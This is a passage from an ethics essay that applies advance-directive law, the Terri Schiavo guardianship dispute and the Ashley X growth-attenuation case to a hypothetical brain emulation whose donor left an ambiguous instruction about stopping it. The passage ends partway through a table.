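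Dresser's point about ignorance seems to deserve more weight the less people knew when writing their instructions. The Dutch woman had watched her mother and two brothers live with dementia in nursing homes, but when Ruth signed her form, nobody had ever seen an impaired emulation.

### When a directive might govern someone else

Hart (2025), in *Research Advance Directives*, also attributes to Dresser a more radical objection, that severe psychological change replaces one person with another. If so, following the directive would let the person who signed it dispose of someone else's life. The philosopher David DeGrazia discussed this difficulty in 1999 as "the someone else problem".

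Allen Buchanan had already offered an answer in *Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem* (1988). Even if staying the same person depends on psychological continuity, meaning connections of memory, character and intention, somebody still has to decide how much continuity is enough. If the threshold is low, almost every patient who can still think as a person is the same person who signed the directive. A patient who falls below it has lost so much that she is no longer a person, so there is no second person for the directive to wrong. The person who signed can still have interests in what happens afterwards, as people do in what happens to their property after death. A patient who can still feel pain keeps a claim against being hurt, but that claim is narrower than a person's right to decide.

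DeGrazia rejects the assumption about continuity, arguing in *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005) that each of us is essentially a living human animal. On his view, the animal that signed the directive is the same one that now has dementia, however much its mind has changed, so the directive is not being applied to someone else. He treats a person's sense of her own life story as a separate matter that can still affect how much weight her instructions deserve.

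Hart also defends the view that someone with dementia is still the same person, by counting taste, affection, manners, and responses to music as part of a person, along with memory and reasoning, which they can outlast. This has some appeal to anyone who has visited a relative with dementia, but it is less clear why a surviving love of music should give force to a signed refusal of treatment.

DeGrazia's answer fails for an emulation, because the human animal that was Ruth is dead and the emulation is not an animal. On his view, even a perfectly working emulation would be someone else, if it were anyone. Hart's answer relies partly on gesture and appearance, which the emulation may lack. That leaves Buchanan's answer, on which an emulation that recognises the voice of Ruth's husband has some continuity with her and might count as her if the threshold is low.

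Suppose the laboratory also ran a lucid emulation from the same scan. The lucid and confused emulations would both be continuous with Ruth, but they would be two individuals, with different experiences and possibly opposite wishes. They can't both be identical to her, since they are not identical to each other. If her instruction bound only an emulation that was identical to her, it could lose its authority over the confused one merely because a technician started another copy, which would be absurd.

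It is better to let the authority of Ruth's instruction depend on continuity itself, which can be strong or weak and can hold between Ruth and several emulations. This follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that identity matters less than the psychological connections that normally come with it. Rothblatt's claim that donor and copy are one person then becomes unnecessary. The instruction would keep most of its authority over an accurate emulation and less over one with badly set parameters. Asscher and van de Vathorst cite an argument that dementia removes a person's values without supplying new ones. But a wrong setting could leave an emulation fearless or indifferent to its memories, and it might then have values that Ruth never held.

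The question is harder if the donor is still alive. Under Dutch law, a person may revoke her directive for as long as she is able to. If Ruth had survived the scan, she could have revoked hers a year later because she had come to see life in a confused state more favorably. The emulation would have had no part in that change of mind, so it is hard to see why the emulation's protection should depend on it. The fairest rule would probably fix the instruction at the moment of the scan, when the two last shared a mind, and treat anything the donor says later as a witness's opinion.

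The form might also bind the laboratory as a promise, whether or not the emulation is Ruth, because she allowed the scan on a stated condition and the laboratory accepted her brain on those terms. But a promise to one person cannot justify harming another. If the emulation is someone else and has a life worth living, the laboratory could not delete it to keep its promise to Ruth, just as a couple could not abandon a child because of an agreement they made before she was born. The promise is a much stronger reason not to run the emulation for the laboratory's own purposes.

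### Instructions about joining research

Research advance directives are the existing practice closest to Ruth's form. In these documents, a person with capacity states which studies, if any, she would join after losing it, and what limits she sets. Hart supports them because dementia trials turn away so many people who cannot consent. Of 3,290 people screened for one trial, only 28% were eligible to consent.

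Hart distinguishes two kinds of authority a directive can have. A "sovereign" directive overrides what the patient now seems to want. A "supplemental" one adds the earlier person's authority to a willingness the patient still shows. He thinks directives about treatments such as resuscitation must be sovereign, because they apply when the patient can no longer express a view. He thinks research directives should be only supplemental, and that researchers should never use one to compel an unwilling patient.

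There is little good data on how often people make research directives or how often researchers follow them, so the case for them rests mainly on principle. It can also be unclear when a directive takes effect, because assessors disagree about whether a person has lost capacity. Hart cites a study in which five clinicians assessing people with Alzheimer's disease agreed about capacity in only 56% of cases. In another study, 99 psychiatrists judged the same patient and split roughly 40 to 60. A laboratory that wanted to rely on an emulation's earlier consent, or to disregard its present refusal, might therefore find an assessor who would say it lacked capacity.

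Ruth's consent to emulation was in effect consent to research on whatever emulation resulted. On Hart's approach, that consent could support continued research only while the emulation seemed willing, so the laboratory could not use it to keep a distressed emulation in a study. But unlike a patient, who can go home after leaving a trial, an emulation that leaves a study may have no other machine to run on. Ending its part in the research and ending its existence should therefore be separate decisions, even if both involve the same machine.

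### Reading Ruth's sentence

Ruth wrote, "if I am confused and suffering, do not keep me running". If Dutch law protected the emulation as it protects patients, nobody could delete it yet. The law requires that the suffering have no prospect of improvement, but the laboratory expects its modification to reduce the distress. The law also requires that there be no reasonable alternative, and pausing the emulation is an obvious one.

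People could disagree about whether the emulation is "suffering" in the sense Ruth meant. The Dutch woman had only a few tolerable hours a day, and the review committee accepted that suffering need not be constant. Ruth's emulation shows distress for a third of its running time. Most people would call that suffering, and Ruth did not write "unbearable" or "constant". But if the signs of distress turned out to be a fault in the speech output and the emulation felt no distress, her condition would not be met. Confusion alone would not meet it either, because she required both confusion and suffering.

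Pausing the emulation would comply with the word "running" in her instructions as well as deleting it would, but the Supreme Court's method also requires asking what she was afraid of. If she feared living in confused misery, a pause would end that just as well. But if she hated the idea of surviving as a damaged remnant for others to repair, a saved copy is part of what she wanted to avoid. Something she said to a nurse or a friend during her cancer treatment could help show which it was. Without such evidence, the review committee's caution about irreversible acts favours the pause.

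The District Court's objection to making a directive meaningless limits the use of pauses. If a laboratory stopped the emulation each night and restarted it unchanged each morning, it would follow the donor's instruction for only a few hours at a time. A pause respects her instruction only if nobody resumes the emulation while it would still be both confused and suffering.

Suppose the emulation began to say "not yet" whenever someone mentioned stopping. Under the Supreme Court's rule, these words would not automatically cancel what Ruth wrote, but they could be evidence that the emulation's calmer hours were good. Dworkin would give the words little weight against her settled values. Dresser would want to know how the emulation's life was going before anyone consulted the form. Dworkin and Dresser would disagree most about a cheerful, confused emulation, which Ruth's sentence does not cover.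 For the distressed emulation, both could accept a pause while the laboratory looked for a remedy, though Dresser would regret the calm hours the emulation lost.

A better form would have prevented some of this. Before scanning, the laboratory could have asked Ruth whether "stopping" meant pausing or deleting, how long a pause could last, and what improvement would justify a restart. It could also have asked whether her answers covered every copy and whether the emulation's own objection should override them.

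## Court-appointed guardians and the Terri Schiavo case

Ruth left a sentence to interpret, but Terri Schiavo, a young Florida woman whose heart stopped in 1990, had written nothing about medical treatment. Her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would have wanted to live on a feeding tube. Florida's courts dealt with the dispute from 1998 to 2005, while the state legislature and then Congress tried to change the outcome. Her husband was her court-appointed guardian throughout, but a judge made the decision to remove the feeding tube, which ended her life.

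### How courts appoint, limit and remove guardians

An American court can appoint a guardian for an adult who can no longer decide for herself. In Florida, someone petitions the court, a committee of three examines the person, and a lawyer represents her. If the judge finds that she lacks capacity, he must consider less drastic arrangements, such as a power of attorney she signed earlier. He should then remove only the rights she cannot exercise, so a guardian may control only her money or only her medical care.

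Florida also requires a guardian to get specific permission from the court for some decisions, including consent to an experimental procedure on the ward, the person under guardianship. The judge may allow the procedure if it would benefit the ward directly and is meant to save her life or prevent serious harm to her health, or if it is meant to help her regain abilities.

Each year the guardian files a plan for the ward's care and, if he handles her money, financial accounts. The court can remove him for reasons that include neglecting his duties, abusing his powers and developing a conflict of interest with her. This oversight works only if somebody reads the reports or a relative cares enough to complain.

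### Michael Schiavo as guardian

Terri was 26 when she collapsed. Jay Wolfson recounts in *The Rule in Terri's Case* (2005) that her brain went without oxygen for about twelve minutes. After a month in a coma she entered a persistent vegetative state, now also called unresponsive wakefulness. In June 1990 a court appointed her husband, Michael, as her guardian, and her parents, Robert and Mary Schindler, did not object. Michael took her to California for an experimental brain implant, and for several years he and Mary looked after her together.

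Michael and the Schindlers fell out in February 1993, soon after malpractice claims had brought him about $300,000 and put about $750,000 into a fund for Terri's care. According to the University of Miami's timeline of the case, they quarrelled over her therapy, and Michael claimed that the Schindlers had demanded a share of the money. That July the Schindlers asked the court to remove him as guardian. John Pecarek, the first of three guardians ad litem in the case, reported that Michael had acted appropriately and attentively, and the court dismissed the suit.

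Michael later lived with another woman and had children with her. Many people thought this disqualified him from speaking for his wife, but the courts repeatedly found no legal ground to remove him.

In May 1998 Michael petitioned the court to authorise the removal of the feeding tube. Florida law would have let him decide as Terri's proxy and wait for somebody to challenge him. He asked the court to decide instead because the family disagreed and because he stood to inherit whatever remained in the fund. In *Guardianship of Schiavo*, the opinion on the first appeal, Altenbernd (2001) pointed out that the Schindlers possibly had a financial interest too, since the money would presumably go to them if Michael divorced Terri. Altenbernd saw no evidence that either side was acting for gain.

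Michael's request moved the authority to decide to the trial court, which in such a case "essentially serves as the ward's guardian", in Altenbernd's words. The judge made his own finding about what Terri wanted, and her carers had to follow his order or be in contempt of court. In *The (Surprising) Truth About Schiavo*, the law professor Carter Snead (2006) therefore rejects the popular view that the courts preferred a husband to parents.

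### Richard Pearse's report and the evidence of Terri's wishes

The court appointed the lawyer Richard Pearse as the second guardian ad litem. The Washington Examiner's *The Guardian* (2003), an article by an opponent of removing Terri's feeding tube, quotes his December 1998 report at length. Pearse accepted that Terri was in a persistent vegetative state. He also found that in 1994 Michael had refused treatment for an infection, then changed his mind after the nursing home sought to intervene.

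At that time, only Michael claimed Terri would have refused life support. Pearse thought Michael was less credible because he would inherit a fund that then held over $713,000 and because Terri's death would let him get on with his own life. Pearse recommended that the court refuse the petition. Michael's lawyer tried and failed to have Pearse removed for bias, but the court discharged him after receiving his report and did not replace him.

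By the trial in January 2000, two more witnesses had come forward. Wooster reports in *In re The Guardianship of Theresa Marie Schiavo* that Michael's brother and sister-in-law both testified that Terri had told them she did not want to be kept alive artificially. This testimony from the guardian's own relatives filled the gap in the evidence that Pearse had identified. The timing looks suspicious to Michael's critics, though relatives may not realise that a casual remark matters until a lawyer asks about it.

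The court also heard from Beverly Tyler, who had studied how Americans talk about life support. She described surveys in which most people said they would not want treatment to go on indefinitely without a reasonable prospect of cure. The survey-based rule that predicted patients' wishes as accurately as their relatives did used the same kind of evidence. Altenbernd doubted that Tyler's testimony was of much use, and warned that a judge who relied on it might decide what was best for the patient instead of what the patient would have chosen.

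Judge George Greer ruled on 11 February 2000 that Terri would have chosen to have her feeding tube removed. Florida required "clear and convincing evidence" of this, the highest standard of proof in American civil cases, and when in doubt, courts had to assume the patient would choose to live. A high threshold for deleting an emulation would serve the same purpose.

Altenbernd acknowledged that Terri's remarks were few and oral, but held that the standard permits a decision even when witnesses conflict. Snead argues that the courts misapplied the standard. In his view, it exists partly to stop judges from replacing a disabled patient's wishes with their own opinion of her quality of life, and it failed to do so here. He is right that a healthy young woman's passing remarks are weak evidence for a decision about her death. But if courts required a written directive, they would keep almost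 every young patient on life support, including those who would have hated it.

The Schindlers also argued that Terri should have had a guardian ad litem at the trial. Altenbernd answered that a guardian ad litem would mostly duplicate the judge's work and might introduce hearsay. This seems too confident, because a judge weighs the evidence the parties bring, and both parties here wanted a particular answer. Nobody at the trial had the job of looking for friends or colleagues whom the two sides had overlooked or preferred not to call. Terri also had no lawyer of her own. According to Baptist Press, Greer later ruled that she was not entitled to one because her guardian was authorised to exercise her rights for her.

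### The parents' challenge and Jay Wolfson's thirty days

Staff removed the tube in April 2001, but two days later another judge ordered them to replace it while the Schindlers pursued a claim that Michael had lied about Terri's wishes. The Schindlers had at first disputed only what Terri wanted, but they were already starting to argue that she was also not in a vegetative state, which brought them into the disability-rights movement (Cerminara, 2005, *Tracking the Schiavo Storm*). In October 2001 the appeal court ordered an examination by five doctors, two chosen by each side and one by the court. Greer heard their evidence a year later and again ordered the tube removed.

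Staff removed the tube for the second time on 15 October 2003. Six days later the Florida legislature passed "Terri's Law", which allowed Governor Jeb Bush to have it put back. The law also required a new guardian ad litem to advise the governor and the court. The chief judge appointed Wolfson, a professor of public health with a law degree, who had thirty days to report.

Wolfson could demand access to Terri and all the records but could not decide anything. He read about 30,000 pages, consulted dozens of specialists and spent time with Terri on twenty of the thirty days. He hoped to disprove the diagnosis. He held her hands, played her music and begged her to respond, but observed only the movements and sounds that she also made when nobody was in the room. CBS News' *Guardian* reported that he concluded there was "no reasonable medical hope" of improvement and recommended that doctors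 test whether she could swallow.

Wolfson also came close to ending the dispute. Under the agreement he drafted, a neutral third party would choose neuroscientists new to the case and have them test Terri in private. If they found any sign of conscious interaction, Michael would hand the guardianship to the Schindlers. If they found none, the Schindlers would let him have the tube removed. The agreement collapsed ten minutes before midnight on 30 November, the night before the report was due. Michael's lawyer was challenging Terri's Law as unconstitutional and could not accept a settlement from a process the same law had created. Wolfson thought the lawyer was correct.

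The Schindlers then asked the court to reappoint Wolfson, but it refused while the challenge to the law was pending. Their filing, *Petitioners' Response to Court's Request Regarding Guardian Ad Litem*, argued that nobody can be both "a neutral arbiter and a zealous advocate". This criticism is fair, because a guardian ad litem investigates for the court, and if he concludes that the evidence supports letting the ward die, nobody is left whose job is to argue for keeping the ward alive.

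Florida's Supreme Court unanimously struck down Terri's Law in September 2004. Staff removed the feeding tube for the last time on 18 March 2005. Three days later President George W. Bush signed an act of Congress that let the Schindlers take their claims to a federal court. The federal judge who heard them refused to order the tube reinserted (Whittemore, 2005). Terri died on 31 March. The medical examiner found massive, irreversible brain damage, consistent with a persistent vegetative state, and no evidence of abuse.

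| Who | What he could do | What he contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Schiavo, guardian | Direct Terri's care, unless the court ordered otherwise | Took the question to court and testified about her wishes |
| Richard Pearse, guardian ad litem | Investigate and recommend | Exposed the conflict of interest and the lack of other witnesses |
| Jay Wolfson, guardian ad litem | See Terri and her records, and report | Checked the diagnosis and nearly settled the dispute |
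| George Greer, judge | Make an order that bound everyone | Decided what Terri would have chosen |

### Patients with nobody to appoint

Terri had two sets of relatives competing to speak for her. When a patient has no relatives, as many don't, a court may appoint a professional guardian, who charges fees, or a public guardian, whose office serves people with neither family nor money. Nobody keeps a reliable national count of American guardianships. The usual estimate, from the National Center for State Courts, is about 1.3 million adults under guardianship, most of whom have a relative as guardian.

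Public guardians often have too many wards to know any of them well. Florida law allows 40 wards per professional in a public guardian's office, while Pamela Teaster, who led national studies of public guardianship, recommended a limit of 20. The courts that supervise guardians are also short of staff. ProPublica reported in 2024 that New York City had about 17,400 people under guardianship and 157 examiners to review the guardians' reports, and that reviews could take years.

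Appointing a guardian can also take weeks or months, and a patient in intensive care may die first. In a 2007 paper, Douglas White and colleagues found that 5.5% of the patients who died in the intensive care units they studied could not make decisions and had neither a proxy nor an advance directive. Doctors made most of the decisions about life support for these patients without review by a court or hospital committee. English law gives some patients without family an independent advocate.

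When supervision of a guardian fails, the ward may be the person least able to complain. The US Government Accountability Office examined twenty cases in 2010 and found that guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. In 2019 a 75-year-old man died in a Tampa hospital after his professional guardian, who had several hundred wards, signed a do-not-resuscitate order for him. Investigators found that he had wanted to be resuscitated. Florida has since required guardians, except in some emergencies, to get a court's approval before signing such an order. These cases show how much one guardian can do before anybody checks, but not how common abuse is, because they came to light for being bad.

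### The case for support instead of guardianship

Some critics think that guardianship itself wrongs the ward, so better supervision would not solve the problem. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity here means having rights and being able to exercise them, for example by refusing treatment or signing a lease. It differs from mental capacity, which doctors assess. The article also requires states to provide the support people need to exercise their legal capacity.

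The committee that monitors the Convention interpreted this article in General Comment No. 1 (2014). It said that states may not use a finding of mental incapacity to take away someone's legal capacity, and that they should therefore abolish guardianship and other systems of substitute decision-making, not just offer support alongside them. Under supported decision-making, a person chooses people she trusts to explain her options, help her think about them and communicate her choice, but she makes the choice herself. Texas recognised supported decision-making agreements in 2015. The United States has signed the Convention but has not ratified it.

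The committee's objection is strong against a system in which a judge can transfer all of a person's rights to a stranger because she failed some tests. It is harder to apply to a patient like Terri. Nobody could find out what she wanted by asking her, so a supporter could not have helped her communicate a choice. Someone still had to decide about the feeding tube, since leaving it in was also a decision. When Australia and Canada ratified the Convention, they declared that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

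Under the General Comment, if a person's will and preferences cannot practicably be determined after significant efforts, those acting for her should follow the "best interpretation" of them rather than her best interests. Peru adopted this approach in its 2018 civil code reform. A Peruvian judge can appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express her will, and the supporter must consider the course of her life, what she said in similar situations and what people she trusted know about her.

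This looks much like substituted judgment, since Florida's courts also asked what Terri would have chosen and used the same sort of evidence. But here a guardian who runs out of evidence may not fall back on his own view of a good life, and must keep looking for the ward's. Critics reply that the evidence sometimes does run out, or never existed, as with the composite emulation Emma. They say a guardian who claimed to interpret the ward's values would then be deciding by best interests instead.

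The psychiatrist George Szmukler has also pointed out that a person's will, meaning her settled values, can conflict with her present preferences, much as Dworkin's critical interests can conflict with experiential ones. The General Comment does not specify whether the person's will or her preferences should prevail.

### Awareness that behaviour does not show

Wolfson looked for a response at the bedside because doctors usually diagnose a vegetative state that way. The year after Terri died, Adrian Owen and colleagues showed that a patient can be aware without giving any such response. The Oxford researcher Mackenzie Graham describes the method in *Choosing now for later*. Researchers asked patients in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis for thirty seconds and then relax, several times over. In some patients who had never responded at the bedside, the brain area that prepares movement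 became active on request, as it does in healthy people. A few later answered questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and a walk through their house for "no".

Graham estimated that such patients make up about 15% of those repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative. A larger study by Yelena Bodien and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2024) found the share to be 25% among 241 unresponsive patients. The study also tested 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, and only 38% showed this ability on the scan or brain-wave recording. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

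A guardian who relies on behaviour alone could easily be wrong about his ward, and should ask for these tests before an irreversible decision if any hospital can do them. But a positive result would not settle what he should choose. Graham imagines a patient, Frieda, who has shown no awareness in the two months since a road accident, although her brain responds to a recording of her own voice. Her husband thinks she would refuse to live with severe disability, and her parents hope she will recover. If a scan showed that she was conscious, her parents would have a reason to hope, but her husband would have a reason to fear that she was suffering. Even a patient who can answer "yes" and "no" may lack the capacity to decide about life support.

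Early decisions make this worse. Graham cites a study in which about half of the withdrawals of treatment after brain injury happened within 72 hours, long before anyone could be confident about recovery. Terri Schiavo, by contrast, had fifteen years in which to recover, and much of her cortex was gone, so a scan would probably not have changed the decision.

An emulation with a badly set speech output might likewise understand far more than it can say. The laboratory could check for this more easily than a hospital can, because it can record activity anywhere in the model. But it would have no good baseline for the recording, because nobody has a healthy emulation, whereas Owen's team knew what healthy brains do when people imagine tennis. Scans of Ruth from before her death would help if she had done the same tasks while being scanned.

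### A guardian for Ruth's emulation

If a court treated Ruth's emulation as a person and followed Florida's rules, it would first forbid anyone to delete or alter the emulation while the case was pending. The examiners would find that the emulation lacks the capacity to decide on the modification, but a judge who took Article 12 seriously would also ask what support it had received. Technicians could repair the speech output, shorten each question or let the husband ask it. The emulation speaks in fragments and reacts to its surroundings, so it is not in Terri's position, and a guardian would have to keep consulting it.

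A court could well appoint Ruth's husband. Michael remained Terri's guardian despite a new family and a large inheritance, and Ruth's husband has shown no worse motive than wanting her company. But a guardian controls more than the final decision. Pearse wrote that Michael had isolated Terri from her parents, who struggled to get her medical and financial records. If Ruth's husband had the same control, her brother might never learn how much distress the emulation was in. An outsider with a duty to consult both men and give them the same records would be better. The laboratory should have no part in choosing this person.

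The guardian would not need to be a neuroscientist, as long as he knew what to ask for and could check the answers. He would need the power Wolfson had to see the ward and every record, which for an emulation would include the logs of each run. He would also need an independent modeller who could say whether the distress came from a faulty setting and what the modification was likely to erase. Qualified modellers would be scarce, and most would either work for a company that makes emulations or hope to.

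Guardians normally take their fees from the ward's money, or from public funds if she has none. Terri's fund shows how legal costs can deplete a ward's money. According to the Washington Examiner, Michael said in 2003 that only about $50,000 was left and that most of the rest had gone to his lawyers. Ruth's emulation has no money unless she left it some. The fairest source is the laboratory, which created the need for a guardian. It should pay a fixed sum to the court before the first run, because a guardian who billed the laboratory every month would have a reason to please it.

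Guardians could become overloaded much faster than they do with patients. A laboratory could make a hundred copies of Ruth's emulation in an afternoon, and each would be a new ward with its own experiences. The only practical rule may be that nobody can start a copy until it has a guardian with time for it.

The guardian could order a pause himself, because it is reversible, but would need the judge's permission for the modification, which is plainly experimental. The judge would have to consider whether relief from distress is a direct benefit if the emulation loses part of its memory as a result. Some legal systems restrict permanent alterations of a person more tightly than this. Deletion would require clear and convincing evidence that Ruth would have wanted it. Her form is better evidence than anything Greer had, but its wording is ambiguous, so a court that favours life in cases of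 doubt should refuse to allow deletion.

Florida's courts could not keep Terri alive without continuing the disputed treatment. A judge in Ruth's case could preserve the emulation by pausing it, and could use the pause to revive the kind of bargain that Wolfson drafted. The husband and brother would agree in advance on an independent search for the cause of the distress. If the modellers found a repair that spared the memories, the brother would accept a restart. If they found none by an agreed date, the husband would accept keeping the emulation paused until the guardian or the court had reason to look again.

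## Modifying a person who cannot consent and the case of Ashley X

In the state of Washington, a court-appointed guardian can, without returning to court, refuse treatment that would only prolong a terminally ill ward's dying. But he needs a court order to consent to electroconvulsive therapy or sterilisation, even though death is more final than either. One explanation is that refusing treatment leaves the ward's body alone, while agreeing to an alteration lets doctors act on it, and she may live with the result for decades. American states also have a long history of sterilising disabled people for other people's reasons.

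The laboratory's proposal to alter Ruth's emulation raises this separate question of authority. In the best-known recent case, doctors in Seattle permanently changed the body of a six-year-old girl, known publicly as Ashley X, at her parents' request.

### What the doctors did and why the parents asked

Two of the doctors involved, Gunther and Diekema, described the case in a medical journal article, *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability* (2006). They reported that Ashley had lasting brain damage of unknown cause and that her development had never passed that of an infant. At six she could not sit up, walk or use language, and she was fed through a tube. She smiled and made sounds when people showed her affection. Her specialists expected no significant improvement.

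Ashley entered puberty early and began to grow fast. Her parents looked after her at home and feared that she would become too heavy for them, leaving her care "in the hands of strangers". They and Daniel Gunther, a hormone specialist, planned to keep her small with high doses of oestrogen, which makes the growing ends of the bones close early. Surgeons first removed her uterus because the oestrogen would have caused bleeding and her parents were worried about menstruation. Gunther and Diekema estimated that the hormone treatment could make an average boy who started at five as much as 60 cm shorter and over 45 kg lighter as an adult. They had no direct experience of using it in young children and thought blood clots were the main danger.

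Surgeons also removed Ashley's breast buds, which the journal article did not mention. This became widely known in January 2007, when her parents explained their reasons on a blog. They wrote that Ashley's biggest problems were discomfort and boredom, and that a smaller, lighter child would be more comfortable lying down and could join in meals and car trips. They also wrote that without a uterus or breasts she would avoid period pain, pregnancy through abuse, and breast cancer. An early version of the blog added that large breasts might "sexualize" her to a carer. Her parents denied doing any of this to make their own work easier.

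### How the advice to go to court was lost

In May 2004, the hospital's ethics committee met Ashley and her parents and agreed that the likely benefits to her outweighed the risks. Its advice was not binding, and its members said they could not judge whether sterilising her was legal. They told the parents to hire a lawyer and obtain a "court review".

The parents' lawyer wrote to Ashley's father in June that the parents did not need a court order, because sterilisation was not the sole purpose of the treatment. The father gave the letter to the doctors. The surgeon mistook it for the court review, got the approval of the hospital's medical director, and operated. Nobody had argued Ashley's side before a judge, and nobody involved seems to have noticed that the opinion came from a lawyer the parents were paying.

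This sequence comes from Washington Protection & Advocacy System's *Investigative Report Regarding the “Ashley Treatment”* (2007). The organisation, WPAS for short, is a private non-profit body with federal authority to investigate the abuse and neglect of disabled people. Its investigators concluded that the hysterectomy had broken state law. They relied mainly on *In re Hayes*, a 1980 case in which Washington's Supreme Court held that a parent cannot consent to the sterilisation of a disabled child. A judge has to decide, after a hearing at which someone with no stake in the outcome represents the child. Those who want the operation have to prove nine points by clear, cogent and convincing evidence, including that:

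- the child cannot make the decision and is unlikely to become able to in the foreseeable future;
- she is likely to have sex soon in circumstances likely to make her pregnant;
- no less drastic form of contraception would work;
- science is not close to an advance in treating her disability.

A judge would have found it hard to approve Ashley's operation under this test. The court in *Hayes* thought even a sixteen-year-old's future was too uncertain for anyone to prove some of the points. The test also treats sterilisation as contraception, which was only a small part of what Ashley's parents wanted.

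Their lawyer had also argued that a later Washington case was different because the girl in it could testify, whereas Ashley could not talk and did not know what a child was. WPAS replied that constitutional rights do not shrink as a disability becomes more severe. This principle would matter a great deal for emulations, because if severe impairment weakened the protection, a laboratory could make an emulation easier to alter by choosing settings that impaired it more.

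No statute or ruling covered the hormones or the removal of the breast buds. Based on their lawyers' opinion, the investigators thought a court would probably require a hearing for these too, since both are invasive and permanent, but no court has ruled on this in Ashley's case.

The hospital accepted the finding about the hysterectomy and disciplined nobody, blaming a failure of its systems. According to the blog post *Ashley X procedure done without required court order by hospital* (2007), it signed an enforceable five-year agreement. It had to obtain a court order that was no longer open to appeal before limiting a disabled patient's growth or, except in an emergency, sterilising her. It also agreed to inform WPAS of such orders, add a disability advocate to the ethics committee, program its computers to stop staff scheduling the operations without an order, and have its pharmacy check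 prescriptions for high doses of hormones where possible.

A laboratory could enforce the same safeguard more thoroughly than a hospital, because its software could block any change to an emulation's parameters until someone outside the company entered a key. The surgeon in Seattle acted on a letter he had misunderstood, and this kind of lock would have stopped him.

### Why irreversible changes lie outside a parent's power

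Canada's and Australia's highest courts agree that a parent cannot authorise sterilisation that treats no illness. They disagree about whether a judge can.

The Canadian case concerned "Eve", a 24-year-old woman with a mild to moderate intellectual disability. She also had extreme expressive aphasia and could not put her thoughts into words, so even a psychiatrist could not be sure what she understood. She had become close to a male student at her school, and they had talked of marriage. Her mother, a widow approaching sixty, feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she herself would have to raise the child, so she asked for permission to have Eve sterilised.

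In *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously refused to authorise Eve's sterilisation for non-medical reasons. Courts have an ancient power, called *parens patriae*, to protect people who cannot look after themselves. Justice Gérard La Forest, writing for the court, held that judges may use it only for the benefit of the protected person, however heavy the burden on her family. He thought non-medical sterilisation could never safely be shown to benefit her. He quoted an English judge's earlier principle that a court should not risk "damage to children which it cannot repair", and noted that science might one day relieve Eve's disability. If society wanted such operations, he said, the legislature would have to authorise them, subject to Canada's Charter of Rights.

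Six years later, the parents of a fourteen-year-old Australian girl called "Marion" asked whether they could lawfully consent to the removal of her uterus and ovaries. Marion had an intellectual disability, severe deafness and epilepsy. In *Secretary, Department of Health and Community Services v. J.W.B. and S.M.B.* (1992), four of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia wrote jointly that her parents could not consent to the operation, but that the Family Court could authorise it if it was in her best interests.

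The Australian judges required a court's approval because there was a significant risk of a wrong decision, which would do grave harm. Irreversibility alone was not enough, since parents may agree to the removal of an appendix, which is also irreversible. The judges gave several reasons for expecting mistakes. People often misjudge what a disabled child can understand or may come to understand. Doctors dominate a decision that is social and psychological as well as medical. The parents, who carry the burden of care, may have legitimate interests that conflict with the child's.

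They made an exception for sterilisation that is a by-product of surgery to treat a disease or malfunction. The lawyer for Ashley's parents made a similar argument about purpose, but it would probably have failed in Australia too, because growing is not a disease and her uterus was healthy.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the danger of an irreversible mistake. La Forest reasoned that judges know too little about disability to be trusted with such a decision, so they should not have the power to make it. The Australian judges expected a hearing to catch many of the mistakes. The Canadian rule gives stronger protection against a prejudiced judge, but someone who would benefit from a prohibited operation has to wait for a legislature to allow it. The rule also depends heavily on the meaning of "therapeutic". La Forest allowed operations necessary for mental as well as physical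 health, and a determined lawyer could argue that many operations meet that test.

In Australia, girls gained this protection later than women. The Australian Human Rights Commission notes that tribunals in most states were already ruling on the sterilisation of disabled adults in the 1980s.

The Australian judges based their decision on personal inviolability, the principle that nobody may interfere with another person's body without lawful authority, and declined to base it on a right to have children. Their reasoning is therefore easier to extend to emulations, which cannot have children in any ordinary sense. An emulation has no biological body, but it feels and thinks with its connections and parameters, so interfering with them would be at least as intimate as surgery.

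### Comfort and home care against bodily integrity

Gunther and Diekema saw no conflict between Ashley's interests and her parents', and argued that the treatment benefited both. If she stayed light, people could lift her in their arms instead of using a hoist and would move her more often, which would mean more stimulation, fewer medical complications and more time with the family. She might also live at home for years longer. They thought being short would do her little harm, because she would never look for a job or a partner.

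They may well be right about much of this. A child who notices little except comfort, faces and voices has much to gain from staying with people who love her. But their evidence came from one patient, about a year into treatment, and the benefits were predictions. Some of the parents' reasons were also weaker than others. Removing a girl's breast buds so that a carer will not desire her makes her undergo surgery to prevent abuse by someone else. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which WPAS cites, had already warned that sterilisation is no substitute for a safe home.

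Disability organisations objected mainly to who had made the decision and on what assumptions. In Disability Scoop's *‘Ashley Treatment’ Violates Disability Rights*, Curt Decker of the National Disability Rights Network condemned doctors and guardians for deciding together to remove a child's body parts "based on assumptions about their awareness and quality of life". WPAS added that nobody would have proposed the treatment for a child without a disability. Gunther and Diekema could reply that being short would disadvantage such a child in ways it would not disadvantage Ashley. That reply works for height, but a person's right to bodily integrity does not normally depend on whether they will notice the loss.

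Critics also think that families should get more help so that nobody needs to make the child smaller. In *Growth Attenuation* (2026), the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, a professional body, restated the opposition it first adopted in 2007 and called for better support at home, in school and in the community. This is the right aim for policy, but it does little for a parent whose back is failing now. *Navigating Growth Attenuation in Children with Profound Disabilities* (2010) reports that a group of twenty people tried to write guidance for doctors and could not reach a consensus, although most accepted a compromise.

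Ashley's parents also objected to court review, which they said would put "an onerous burden on already over-burdened families", according to *Ashley Treatment, Then and Now* (2010). The High Court of Australia had conceded that most parents could not afford the proceedings, that delay could be painful and that a contest between opposing lawyers was often a poor way to decide. It also accepted that a judge will usually just confirm what the guardians want when a child's incapacity is profound and permanent and her guardians have no conflicting interest. Ashley's case may have been one of these. The court still required hearings, because it could find no rule that would identify such cases beforehand.

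### Four kinds of change to an emulation

A laboratory could alter an emulation for many reasons, and holding a trial over every corrected parameter would be excessive. The table shows one possible way to divide the work, assuming that the emulation lacks capacity to decide and has an independent guardian.

| Kind of change | Example | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|
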